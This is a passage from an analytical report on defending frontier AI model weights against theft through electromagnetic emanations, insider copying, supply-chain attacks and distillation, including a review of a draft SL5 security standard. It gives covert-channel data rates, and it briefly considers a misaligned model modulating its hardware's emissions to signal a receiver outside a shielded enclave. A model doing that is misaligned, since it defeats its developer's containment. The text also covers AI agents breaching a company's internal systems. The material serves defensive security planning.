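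The figure of 926 days applies only to machines without hidden components. Attackers who can add hardware can send data much faster. MIRI cites an experiment that used sound to send 17 megabits per second through about six centimetres of steel, a rate at which a terabyte would take between five and six days. It also thinks purpose-built devices could send at least several megabits per second along power lines. The steel experiment used carefully prepared surfaces, however, and an inspector who found an ultrasonic transmitter in an AI server would know it didn't belong there.

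### Smaller weights, more transmitters

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights before sending them. Developers already compress models by rounding the weights, but they need the compressed model to run efficiently. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief doesn't need this, and so can make the model smaller by damaging it more severely, then repair it with further training after the theft.

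Brown and colleagues tested this on a small public model with 1.5 billion parameters. They reduced its weights from 16 bits each to an average of 1.15 and then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14.

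A model with 7 billion parameters did worse, with its score dropping from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight. Random guessing would get about 25%. The model received only a twentieth as much repair training, so a thief with more computing power might recover more of the loss. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, by as much as 160-fold in one case. They base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on tests of what the compressed model could do, so the figure is a reason for concern but too unreliable for planning.

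The saving also depends on how many bits the developer uses to store each weight. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 shrinks the file about 14-fold, but a four-bit file, like Kimi K3's, shrinks only about 3.5-fold.

| Rate | 1 terabyte as stored | Compressed from four bits | Compressed from 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kilobits per second | 309 days | 89 days | 22 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 926 days | 266 days | 67 days |
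| 5 kilobits per second | 51 years | 15 years | 3.6 years |

These times assume that a frontier model would survive compression as well as the smallest model did, which nobody has shown. RAND had already advised developers in 2024 to set caps as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than the file. One reason was that models with four-bit weights still perform decently. Another was that a thief might get dangerous capabilities from only part of a model that uses different weights for different tokens.

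An attacker can also transmit from several devices. Ten compromised machines, each with a separate channel at 100 kilobits per second, could together send a terabyte in 93 days. Separate cables can provide such channels. MIRI calculates that a 10-kilohertz band on one power cable could carry 10 to 67 kilobits per second, depending on the noise. A group of eight racks has 64 such cables, which together could carry up to 4.3 megabits per second, enough to move a terabyte in about 22 days. Commercial power-line filters typically let these low frequencies through because blocking them would also waste power.

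Extra radio transmitters add less capacity when they share a band. If 100 devices transmit to one antenna in the same band, their power adds up but the bandwidth stays the same. If each signal is as strong as the noise, the capacity rises from B × log2(2) to B × log2(101), which is less than seven times as much. If each signal is a thousandth as strong as the noise, 100 devices provide about 95 times the capacity of one. Shielding weakens each signal, so extra transmitters help the attacker most in a well-shielded hall, and the developer should set its limit for the whole hall rather than for each machine.

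### A receiver that nobody finds

BitJabber's signal reached about three metres from a computer in a metal case and more than eight metres from one with a glass panel. In a large data centre on its own land, a receiver at those distances would be well inside the building, so the attacker would have to hide it there and either collect it later or give it another way to send the data out. An antenna on a public road 80 metres away would receive about a hundredth of the power available at 8 metres, before any loss in the walls.

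Many developers rent space in buildings they share with other tenants. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that several companies lease racks side by side in more than 90% of the world's public data centres, which hold about a fifth of global computing capacity. An American company could be training a model one rack away from a Chinese tenant, and landlords rarely say who else is on the floor. Such a tenant has a legitimate reason to keep electronic equipment nearby for years. RAND's SL4 requires the developer to have at least a separate room, which helps, but BitJabber would still have worked through 15 centimetres of concrete between the rooms.

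The longer the transfer takes, the greater the chance that someone discovers it. Brown and colleagues modelled this for theft over a network. If a transfer takes T days and the defender has a chance p of detecting it each day, the attacker finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T. The same formula applies to a hidden receiver. With a 1% chance of discovery each day, an attacker who needed 926 days would succeed about once in 11,000 attempts. If compression cut the transfer to 67 days, the attacker would succeed about 51% of the time. If the daily chance of discovery were only 0.1%, the figure Brown and colleagues assumed for their network attack, even the 926-day transfer would succeed about 40% of the time.

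Regular searches for receivers therefore protect the weights well if a transfer takes years, but much less well if it takes weeks. The formula also doesn't account for partial theft, and a thief who gets part of the model before being discovered may still have something useful.

### Enclosures, noise and inspections

According to MIRI, tests indicate that some enclosures built to a National Security Agency specification weaken radio signals by about 100 decibels at frequencies between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz. If a transmitter used a very wide band of 1 gigahertz and its unshielded signal arrived 1,000 times as strong as the noise, 100 decibels of shielding would reduce its capacity to about 144 bits per second. Sending a terabyte at that rate would take about 1,800 years.

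Reaching 100 decibels of shielding around AI racks would be difficult, because they need powerful airflow, heavy power cables and many optical links, and every opening can leak. MIRI's design uses cheaper metal enclosures around groups of eight racks. To make up for the weaker shielding, the inspectors add unpredictable noise, put filters on the power cables and install sensors that detect unexpected signals. The sensors force an attacker to transmit at low power, which cuts the capacity further. Limiting a 1-gigahertz band to 1 kilobit per second requires the received signal to be about 62 decibels weaker than the noise, and the enclosure only has to provide part of that. A developer copying this design would need legal advice about the noise transmitters, since MIRI leaves open whether the law would allow them.

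MIRI estimates that the parts would cost roughly $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' own price of about $32 million. A hall of 1,000 racks would need between $4 million and $19 million of parts. The range is wide because the power filters, probably the largest item, were hard to price. The estimate also assumes mass production for AI data centres worldwide, so the first company to order such equipment would probably pay more.

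The design also needs guarding and inspection, which MIRI expects to cost more than the enclosures. Taking ten racks apart destructively to look for hidden devices would ruin equipment worth tens of millions of dollars, more than the cost of all the parts for that hall.

A limit of a few kilobits per second does not protect encryption keys. MIRI cites a magnetic channel that sent 40 bits per second through a metal enclosure to a receiver 1.5 metres away. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take more than 6,000 years, but sending a 256-bit key would take 6.4 seconds. A developer that adopted MIRI's limit would still have to guard its encrypted copies of the weights, because an attacker with the key could decrypt them.

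### When the owner is the suspect

MIRI wrote the survey for a different purpose, enforcing a future treaty on AI. Inspectors would monitor a data centre's cables to check that its owner was not secretly training or running forbidden models. The owner is the suspect and might send data around the monitors. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that limits on data flows have different uses in treaties and in protecting weights, but that work on either can help the other.

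Theft is in some ways harder than cheating on a treaty. The owner of a data centre can build hidden hardware into the walls and put a receiver anywhere, while a thief has to smuggle both past the developer. A developer can also open and inspect its own servers whenever it wants, without negotiating access.

Other differences favour the thief. MIRI assumes that exposure would be so damaging that an owner caught cheating once has lost, so inspectors can rely heavily on deterrence, for example by keeping the sensitivity of their sensors secret. But a state whose hidden receiver is discovered in someone else's building may try again, and the developer loses if one attempt succeeds.

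Inspections also work better against a treaty cheat than against a thief. A cheat who wants useful amounts of secret computing would probably need to alter many machines. If a fraction p of the machines contain a hidden device, and every inspection of such a machine finds it, checking n machines at random finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 1% were altered, checking 300 would expose the cheat about 95% of the time. A patient thief might alter only one machine in 10,000, and the same 300 checks would find it only 3% of the time. Adding transmitters speeds up the theft but makes an inspector more likely to find one.

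The low limit also suits a treaty better than it suits theft prevention, since a few kilobits per second is useless for most training that spans several sites. To prevent theft, the limit must still work when the stolen data is compressed or the secret is small. The survey is also based on only three weeks of research. Its author asks for criticism of the list of channels and expects governments to want to build and attack a prototype before relying on the design. Its cost and rate figures are good enough to show that protection need not be ruinously expensive, but not to write the specifications for a building.

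### The break-in comes first

Because a covert channel needs a compromised machine, a developer can spend money on preventing the compromise instead of blocking the signal. In an isolated facility, prevention mainly means checking suppliers, supervising insiders and controlling the devices that staff connect. If an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising a suitable machine and then a 20% chance of getting the model out by radio, the chance of theft by this route is 2%. Halving either probability lowers the chance of theft to 1%.

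Preventing the compromise also protects every other route out of the network. RAND cites a study that identified 17 families of malware that attacked isolated networks over 15 years, all using USB devices and all probably the work of states. One of RAND's experts also said that supposedly isolated classified networks had unintended communications about 300 times a year. A minute on a gigabit connection moves as much data as a week of transmission at 100 kilobits per second, so an attacker inside would probably wait for an unintended connection before resorting to radio. Shielding would not stop data from leaving over that connection.

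Prevention can't fully replace shielding, because a developer can't be certain that thousands of servers from many suppliers are all uncompromised. The case for shielding is strongest where the developer has already restricted USB devices, tested its network's isolation and checked its suppliers, but still has to assume that one machine is compromised. If time is short, MIRI recommends starting with radio signals from standard components and signals on power lines, since an attacker can use both without hidden hardware. These measures would also weaken the signals available to a passive listener.

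## Thefts on record: insiders, intrusions, suppliers and copying by query

As of December 2026, there is no public case of anyone taking weights or keys from an AI company through emanations. Known attackers used employees, the network, suppliers' software or the companies' own public services. Most got documents, personal data or an imitation of a model, and very few got weights.

### Two thousand pages through a notes app

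The best-documented insider is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a network card that moves data between them. They would help someone build a data centre for training models, but they did not include any model's weights.

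Google had software meant to catch suspicious movements of files. According to the indictment, as reported by Jones in The Register, Ding got round it by pasting the contents of confidential files into Apple Notes on a company laptop, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading them. Software that identifies confidential files by their names or labels would have detected only new, unlabelled files.

The volume of data would not have raised an alarm either. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of text take up 6 megabytes, and a terabyte of weights is about 170,000 times larger. Diagrams would add to the total, but the text alone could be sent in roughly an hour under RAND's suggested SL4 limit, which is about 13 kilobits per second for a terabyte of weights. A cap low enough to protect weights therefore does very little to prevent the theft of documents.

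Google discovered the theft because Ding appeared in public. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reports that Ding resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days later, Google learned that Ding had presented as the chief executive of a Chinese company at an investor conference in Beijing. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* recounts that security staff then reviewed surveillance footage and saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days that month when Ding was in China. This was about 19 months after the first upload.

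Ding needed no equipment beyond a company laptop for the theft, and the legal penalty was fairly light. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

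It isn't clear that anyone gained from the documents. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell them. Even so, the US government imposed sanctions over the theft in October 2026 on Ding's startup and four entities connected with an investment firm. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them.

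Google could probably have stopped Ding by blocking uploads from company laptops to personal accounts. He might then have photographed the screen, but photographing 2,000 pages would have been slow. Comparing badge records with login locations might also have exposed his trips to China earlier, although most of the copying was over by then.

### A recorder behind a television

The second insider case is still an accusation. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 over a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations and will go on trial on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*.

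凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's coverage, describes the device as a thumb-sized circuit board and a microphone. Prosecutors say the engineer wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of the room's television around 28 September. OpenAI's staff found it on 30 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which draws on the Justice Department's announcement, adds that the contents were encrypted, so the public doesn't know what the device recorded, if anything.

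ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no camera when the device was placed there. Footage from elsewhere in the office showed the engineer near the room about half a dozen times in September, without permission to use the room. OpenAI then installed a camera, which allegedly recorded the engineer returning to check behind the television. The company said it had used its own models to work out what the device was and where it came from. It had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

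This was eavesdropping with a planted device and did not involve emanations. Metal walls would not have kept a microphone out of the room or stopped it from recording. They could only have blocked a radio link to the outside, if the device had one. The obvious defences were better control over who could enter the room and the searches for unauthorised devices that RAND asks for at SL3.

The case is still relevant to emanations because an insider could plant a radio receiver just as easily. A processor's signals are hard to read mostly because of distance, and an employee with access to the server room can put a receiver close to the processor. Shielding around the building would not help against a receiver inside that stores what it collects. Searches and a ban on personal electronics near the servers would help against both devices.

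### Into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had entered the company's internal systems after running for less than 12 hours. Former members of DOGE, the US government's defunct cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral. Its agents exploited flaws in business programs that Anthropic had bought from other companies, rather than attacking Anthropic's own software, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026).

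Crónica Viva's *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which follows the Washington Post's account, lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages among the data the agents reached. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of information from its IT, sales and personnel systems. It said its monitoring had spotted some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The agents did not reach source code, weights or users' conversations with Claude, and Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

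Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, also reports Anthropic's complaint that Cathedral broke the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research.

Anthropic has the stronger argument about weights. If a company keeps its personnel records and its models on separate systems, someone who can read the records would still find it hard to copy the models. But the records would be useful to a spy planning a theft by another route. Salaries and private messages could help an intelligence service decide whom to bribe, and employees sometimes paste passwords into chat.

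Cathedral's agents got written records of meetings without anyone entering a building. Someone who hides a microphone to learn what executives discuss, as with the recorder at OpenAI, risks arrest when returning to check on it. A developer that shields its conference rooms but stores transcripts in a poorly protected business program would have done better to spend the money on securing that program.

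Cathedral has not published the cost of the operation, but it took under 12 hours of machine time. RAND assumed in its 2024 scores that human experts do most of this work. As agents take over more of it, attackers can try more software flaws against more companies, whereas an emanation attack still needs equipment near the target and usually a person to put it there. For now, this should make network intrusion even more attractive relative to emanation attacks.

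The best defence would have been to give the outside programs less access. Alex Stamos, security chief at the coding company Cognition, told the Post that connecting such programs to corporate systems had become a huge problem for everyone.

### When the supplier is the victim

In the Cathedral case, the suppliers' software had flaws, but nobody had tampered with it. In two other recent cases, attackers compromised the supplier first.

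OpenAI disclosed in November 2025 that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, which tracked how people used OpenAI's website for programmers. The attacker exported names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. Mixpanel detected the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI said the attacker did not get passwords, keys or the contents of anyone's requests, and it stopped using Mixpanel. OpenAI could have prevented most of the damage by not sending Mixpanel its customers' names and email addresses.

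In March 2026, attackers targeted keys more directly by publishing two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free package that programmers use to send requests to many models. The hidden code searched each machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, and sent them to the attackers. The site that distributes the package withdrew both versions within hours, but Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI developers, said it was one of thousands of companies affected. A company that installs only versions it has checked would have avoided the problem.

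No AI developer has reported losing weights this way, but the attack tests the argument that emanations matter because keys are small. That small size also helps a thief who uses software. The poisoned package collected keys from many companies at once, in a usable form, while an antenna would have covered one site and recorded a noisy signal. A developer worried about stolen keys should therefore give checking its software updates much higher priority than shielding its buildings.

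### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is the only theft route that developers have described as industrial in scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI (the developer of Kimi) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax.

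Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. An average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account would not look unusual for a busy customer. Anthropic said it noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

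In the same month, Google described a smaller campaign in which someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its full reasoning. Such reasoning is particularly useful for training another model. Google said its systems recognised the attack as it happened and reduced the risk.

If each answer had 1,000 tokens and the price was $15 per million tokens, the answers in 16 million exchanges would cost roughly $240,000. Accounts, resellers and training the new model would add to that, but collecting the data would still fit within the $1 million budget that RAND assumes for one operation by a criminal syndicate.

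The answers would also take up about 64 gigabytes as plain text, or 6% of a terabyte, at four characters per token. They left through the developer's ordinary service, along with every other customer's answers. Neither shielding nor weight encryption prevents this copying, and a cap on outgoing data has to be high enough for real customers. The developer has to check who its customers are, look for accounts that behave alike, and limit what its models reveal about their reasoning.

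A government that wants to study Claude's exact weights, perhaps to find ways of manipulating the model, would have to steal them, because distillation does not reproduce them.

### The weights that did get out

The best-known public leaks of model weights began with people who already had a legitimate copy. Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model by the French company Mistral appeared online. The company's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

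In both leaks, the developer had already shared the model beyond its own servers, and no break-in was required. Encryption would not have prevented the leaks, because a recipient has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The effective defence is to let outsiders query a model without giving them the file, as the leading American developers now do with their best models.

| Case | What left | Time before discovery | Defence that would probably have worked |
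|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | technical documents | about 19 months | blocking uploads to personal accounts |
| Recorder at OpenAI (alleged) | unknown, at most speech | about two days | controlling entry to the room |
| Cathedral at Anthropic | business records | some activity spotted the same day | less access for outside programs |
| Mixpanel | OpenAI customers' contact details | not public | sending the supplier less data |
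| LiteLLM | passwords and keys | hours | installing only checked versions |
| Distillation of Claude | answers | partly caught while running | checking customers and their behaviour |
| LLaMA and Mistral | weights | days, once posted online | giving no copies to outsiders |

Metal shielding would have made no difference in any of these cases, except possibly that of the recorder. This gives a developer deciding what to fix this year a strong reason to spend on other defenses first, and it agrees with the view of RAND's experts that defending against insiders deserves significant effort.

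### What the cases can tell us about states

Nobody has proved that a government directed any of these thefts. The judge in Ding's case found too little evidence that Ding intended to help the Chinese state. The OpenAI engineer faces no espionage charge, although prosecutors have pointed to frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family. They also say that the Saudi government originally paid for one-way tickets home for the engineer's wife and child. A Saudi military officer later rebooked the flight; the defence says the officer is a relative by marriage. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that in November a judge ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now".

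The failure to detect Ding's theft is more worrying. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's ruling as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet Google, which has one of the world's largest security teams, didn't notice it for 19 months, until Ding gave a public presentation. A trained agent who took the same documents and kept quiet might never have been discovered.

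Companies also have reasons not to publish what they find. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI had told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public. It believed that the hacker was a private individual who had taken no customer data. The theft would probably still not be public knowledge if sources had not told the newspaper about it.

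This makes it risky to compare routes by counting public cases. Suppose spies had succeeded 20 times through insiders and 20 times through emanations. If one insider theft in five became public, we would expect to read about four of them. If only one emanation theft in a hundred became public, there would be an 82% chance of reading about none. The public cases would look much as they do now, even though both routes had succeeded equally often. The Joint Security Commission had the same difficulty in 1994, when it reasoned from the absence of detected attacks.

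Emanation operations can also stay secret for decades. An American officer found a hidden antenna in Japan in 1962, but the public learned of it only when the National Security Agency eventually declassified its account. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so an intelligence service could have intercepted emanations from either company without the public knowing yet.

Use of a stolen model would not necessarily expose the thief. Mistral could identify its leaked model because somebody had posted it online. If a government ran a stolen model on its own computers for its own analysts, the developer would not see anything it could recognise.

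None of this makes it likely that states are stealing weights through emanations. The same reasoning would excuse a lack of evidence for any secret method, including ones that don't work. Distance, noise and the size of the weights are better grounds for doubt than the lack of known cases. Another is that, in the known thefts, attackers could still get what they wanted through ordinary employees and poorly secured software. A state has little reason to set up antennas outside a company where one engineer could upload documents for a year. Once a developer has closed the easier routes, the thefts of 2022 to 2026 are a poorer guide to what the same attacker would try next.

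## The 2026 draft SL5 standard and the case for closing every route

RAND described SL5 in terms too general for an architect or a purchasing department to work from. Thiergart and colleagues have begun turning it into specifications. Version 0.1 of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from spring 2026, calls for radio shielding around every room whose computers can reach the weights, and more shielding around the racks that process the weights. This is stricter than RAND's 2024 report, under which a specialist might have decided that a remote, well-guarded site needed no metal shielding.

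### An option for 2028 or 2029

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025. A small core team leads about 100 specialists from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. They aim to give frontier developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer that decides it needs this level can reach it within six months. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, thinks that without such preparation SL5 will probably come too late, after AI systems have begun to automate AI research (*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*).

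Thiergart and colleagues mainly have automated research in mind. They expect a developer at that stage to earn more from the work its models do internally than from selling access to them. The model can therefore run on a network with no outside connections, which stops customers from distilling it and closes the usual path for intruders. Attackers could still use routes that need no network connection, such as staff, suppliers, stolen drives and emanations.

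The draft adds to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. The catalogue already has a control on emanations, but that control requires organisations to follow national policy based on how the government has categorised or classified the information. A private company's weights normally have no classification, so the draft has to set the requirement itself.

Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare. It includes shielding, which implies that developers must plan for shielding early, even if they use it much later.

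### A shielded room and a shielded rack

The draft's emanation rules first require any system that holds protected information, or can reach it over the network, to be in what the draft calls a Red Zone. This applies to the compute halls and to any office where researchers log in to the isolated network, even one in San Francisco.

Each Red Zone must follow "an applicable subset" of ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on building rooms for secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken enclosure with sound insulation. Windows are allowed only where safety codes demand them, and then they must stay shut and block radio and light. Four measures deal with emanations:

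- Radio shielding keeps signals inside the Red Zone.
- Dedicated power conditioning stops a listener from learning about the computation through the power line.
- All equipment uses cables, and staff remove or disable any wireless parts. Physical removal is safer, because malicious code might switch a disabled radio back on.
- Racks that process protected models must meet NSA 94-106, a National Security Agency specification for shielded enclosures, or an equivalent. The draft gives this as 100 decibels of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

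The draft gives no attenuation figure for the room. It refers builders to TEMPEST/1-92, a government memorandum on laboratory tests for compromising emanations. A builder would need other documents to find out how much attenuation the walls must provide.

Thiergart and colleagues describe the shielded racks as defence in depth, or as a way of separating systems inside one building. Having two layers also helps during repairs, because technicians have to open the rack and its shielding doesn't work while the door is open. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. One rack or another there may therefore be open much of the time, and only the room's shielding would contain its signals.

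### Three controls out of 43

The draft groups its measures into five streams: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain security. Its 43 controls can also be sorted by their main purpose:

| Main purpose | Controls |
|---|---|
| Checking suppliers and their parts | 10 |
| Isolating and encrypting the network | 9 |
| Securing the AI processors | 8 |
| Vetting and supervising staff | 7 |
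| Screening incoming data | 5 |
| Emanations, wholly or partly | 3 |
| Controlling entrances | 1 |

Only one control is entirely about emanations. The rack requirement is part of a control on buying equipment that also covers processors, and the wireless ban is part of a control that also removes cameras and microphones.

The staff rules are far more detailed. The developer must assign every job to one of five sensitivity levels and have staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. It must also interview applicants for the top two levels and their references. It must repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must always be present.

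Developers must also keep an inventory of their suppliers, pass security terms down to the suppliers' subcontractors, and inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays. The draft isolates the weights by confining each Weight Enclave, the part of the network that can use them directly, to a single building. Transfers too large for the enclave's limit on outgoing data must travel on encrypted physical media.

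The number of controls is a poor guide to cost. The rack rule covers every machine that trains, fine-tunes or runs a protected model, which could be most of the expensive hardware on the site. But screening and escorts cost money every year, while a shielded room is mostly a one-time purchase plus maintenance. The count still shows that the draft doesn't treat emanations as the main problem. Later versions will add many ordinary controls from existing high-security baselines, so emanation controls will probably fall below today's 7% of the total.

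### Why a limit on the cables needs shielding

The enclave's limit on outgoing data is the best argument for including emanations, because the limit protects the weights only if the cable is the only way out. RAND suggests a cap of 5% of the weights a year. For a terabyte of weights, the laboratory radio channel that got through concrete would carry about eight times that much in a year, so the cap would give little protection if a developer ignored radio.

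This argument is stronger than the general warning that a top-priority state operation will look for whatever route is left, because it identifies a specific protection that fails without shielding. But it applies only to developers that have that protection.

The draft SL5 standard's second reason for shielding racks is that an advanced model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to communicate. The model would already be inside the enclave, but it would need someone outside with a receiver. It would also have little control over the hardware, because the draft allows only approved, signed code in the enclave and sends the model's own experiments to machines elsewhere. The model could therefore affect the signal only through the computing that produces its answers. Thiergart and colleagues cite no experiment in which a model has done this, and they leave measures aimed specifically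 at misaligned models to later versions. The possibility is reasonable to test, but for now it is a weak reason to buy a shielded rack.

### The routes that money can't close yet

The draft SL5 standard expresses doubt that developers can close some of the other routes. It questions whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help. It describes detecting malicious training data as an unsolved research problem and suggests that the best available methods would fail against a sophisticated attacker. Current AI processors also fall short of the draft's requirements.

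Staffing may be the hardest of these. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that a very high proportion of AI companies' technical staff aren't US citizens, and that some of them are perhaps irreplaceable. Thiergart considered US clearance too slow for the industry and thought that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. Thiergart also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A developer that still does this should remove those copies before it considers shielding the walls of its data centre.

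Engineers know how to build shielding. A company can order an enclosure, measure the signal outside and send the enclosure back if it fails, but it has no comparable test for whether an employee will accept a bribe. So a developer could easily finish shielding before any other part of SL5, even if it isn't the most valuable part.

### Can it wait?

Thiergart and colleagues argue that developers cannot retrofit these capabilities "on short notice when the need becomes urgent". A chip company has to design security features into a processor before manufacturing begins, and a builder has to know about an unbroken metal enclosure before pouring the floor. They note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Halls now under construction will probably still be in use then, and six months is not long enough to replace them.

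By contrast, MIRI's cheap retrofit seems to show that a guarded data centre can add protection to racks it already has. The two positions are closer than they look, because MIRI set out to police a treaty and accepts a leak that could still carry a key. Its retrofit would greatly slow the theft of weights but wouldn't meet the draft's standard of 100 decibels.

The price of parts also leaves out the computing time lost during the work. On MIRI's figure of about $32 million for eight racks, a hall of 1,000 racks costs $4 billion. If that equipment is useful for four years, each week of use is worth about $19 million. A retrofit that took every rack out of service for one week, whether all at once or a few at a time, would therefore lose computing time worth as much as the top of the range for parts.

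But developers replace AI hardware every few years, and they can install shielded racks with the new machines without losing extra time. The building lasts much longer, so the argument for acting now is strong for the room's enclosure, its power supply, and the openings for pipes and cables, but much weaker for the racks. A developer could design the building now to accommodate heavier racks and filters, and buy them later. That would preserve most of the option the Task Force wants at a small part of the cost, provided that a manufacturer has a suitable rack ready when the developer needs it.

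### How much shielding is enough?

The draft SL5 standard lists several open questions, and most of those under physical security affect emanations. One is whether racks need the full 100 decibels of attenuation or whether less would suffice. The answer depends on what else blocks the signal, since the attenuation of a rack and the room around it roughly add up. The table extends the earlier example of a 1-gigahertz transmitter whose unshielded signal arrives 1,000 times as strong as the noise.

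| Attenuation of rack and room together | Capacity | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 decibels | 1.4 megabits per second | 64 days | under a millisecond |
| 80 decibels | 14 kilobits per second | 18 years | 0.02 seconds |
| 100 decibels | 144 bits per second | about 1,800 years | 1.8 seconds |
| 120 decibels | 1.4 bits per second | about 180,000 years | 3 minutes |
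| 160 decibels | 0.00014 bits per second | over a billion years | 20 days |

A 40-decibel rack in a 60-decibel room would protect a terabyte of weights about as well as a 100-decibel rack in an ordinary room. Neither would protect a key from malicious code that could transmit as strongly as the table assumes. Even the full specification in a well-shielded room might only delay the theft of a key by minutes or days. The assumed transmitter is much stronger than anything researchers have produced from ordinary computer parts, so the table shows a worst case. The table suggests that a reduced specification could be enough to stop the weights from leaving.

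The draft also leaves open how low to set the limit on outgoing data. A developer can't sensibly choose its shielding before setting this limit, because the shielding is meant to keep the radio leak small compared with it.

Another open question is the TEMPEST zone classification for Red Zones. Zoning generally sorts locations by how much a signal weakens before it reaches a place where an attacker could listen. A compute hall in the middle of a large guarded site could qualify for lighter measures, while a San Francisco office that shares a wall with another tenant might need the strictest ones. The office also contains algorithmic secrets, which Thiergart considered much harder to protect than weights.

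The draft SL5 standard leaves open which ICD 705 rules apply if a developer wants to protect only weights and keys. It says the answer will differ for a developer that also worries about sabotage, uncontrolled AI systems or stolen research, but it doesn't sort the rules accordingly. Sound insulation seems the obvious requirement to drop from a compute hall, where there are few conversations to overhear, but this needs checking against the actual machines because Genkin and colleagues once extracted keys with a microphone from several metres away. Radio shielding is harder to drop, because a listener is more likely to get keys than anything else.

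Very little public evidence exists to settle these questions. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels, and that outside researchers struggle to study it because the designs are secret. The 100-decibel figure is borrowed from government practice, and without measurements of how strongly a full rack of current processors leaks, it is unclear whether AI racks need that much.

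Finally, the draft lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify the building, though it raises the question of whether this provides meaningful assurance. Self-certification is a serious weakness for shielding, because a bad seam or an unfiltered cable may be impossible to see, so somebody has to measure the signal outside. A security chief whose employer is waiting to switch on several billion dollars of hardware is under pressure to accept a poor result. An outside specialist, from the government or elsewhere, would be a better choice.

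### RAND's smaller facility

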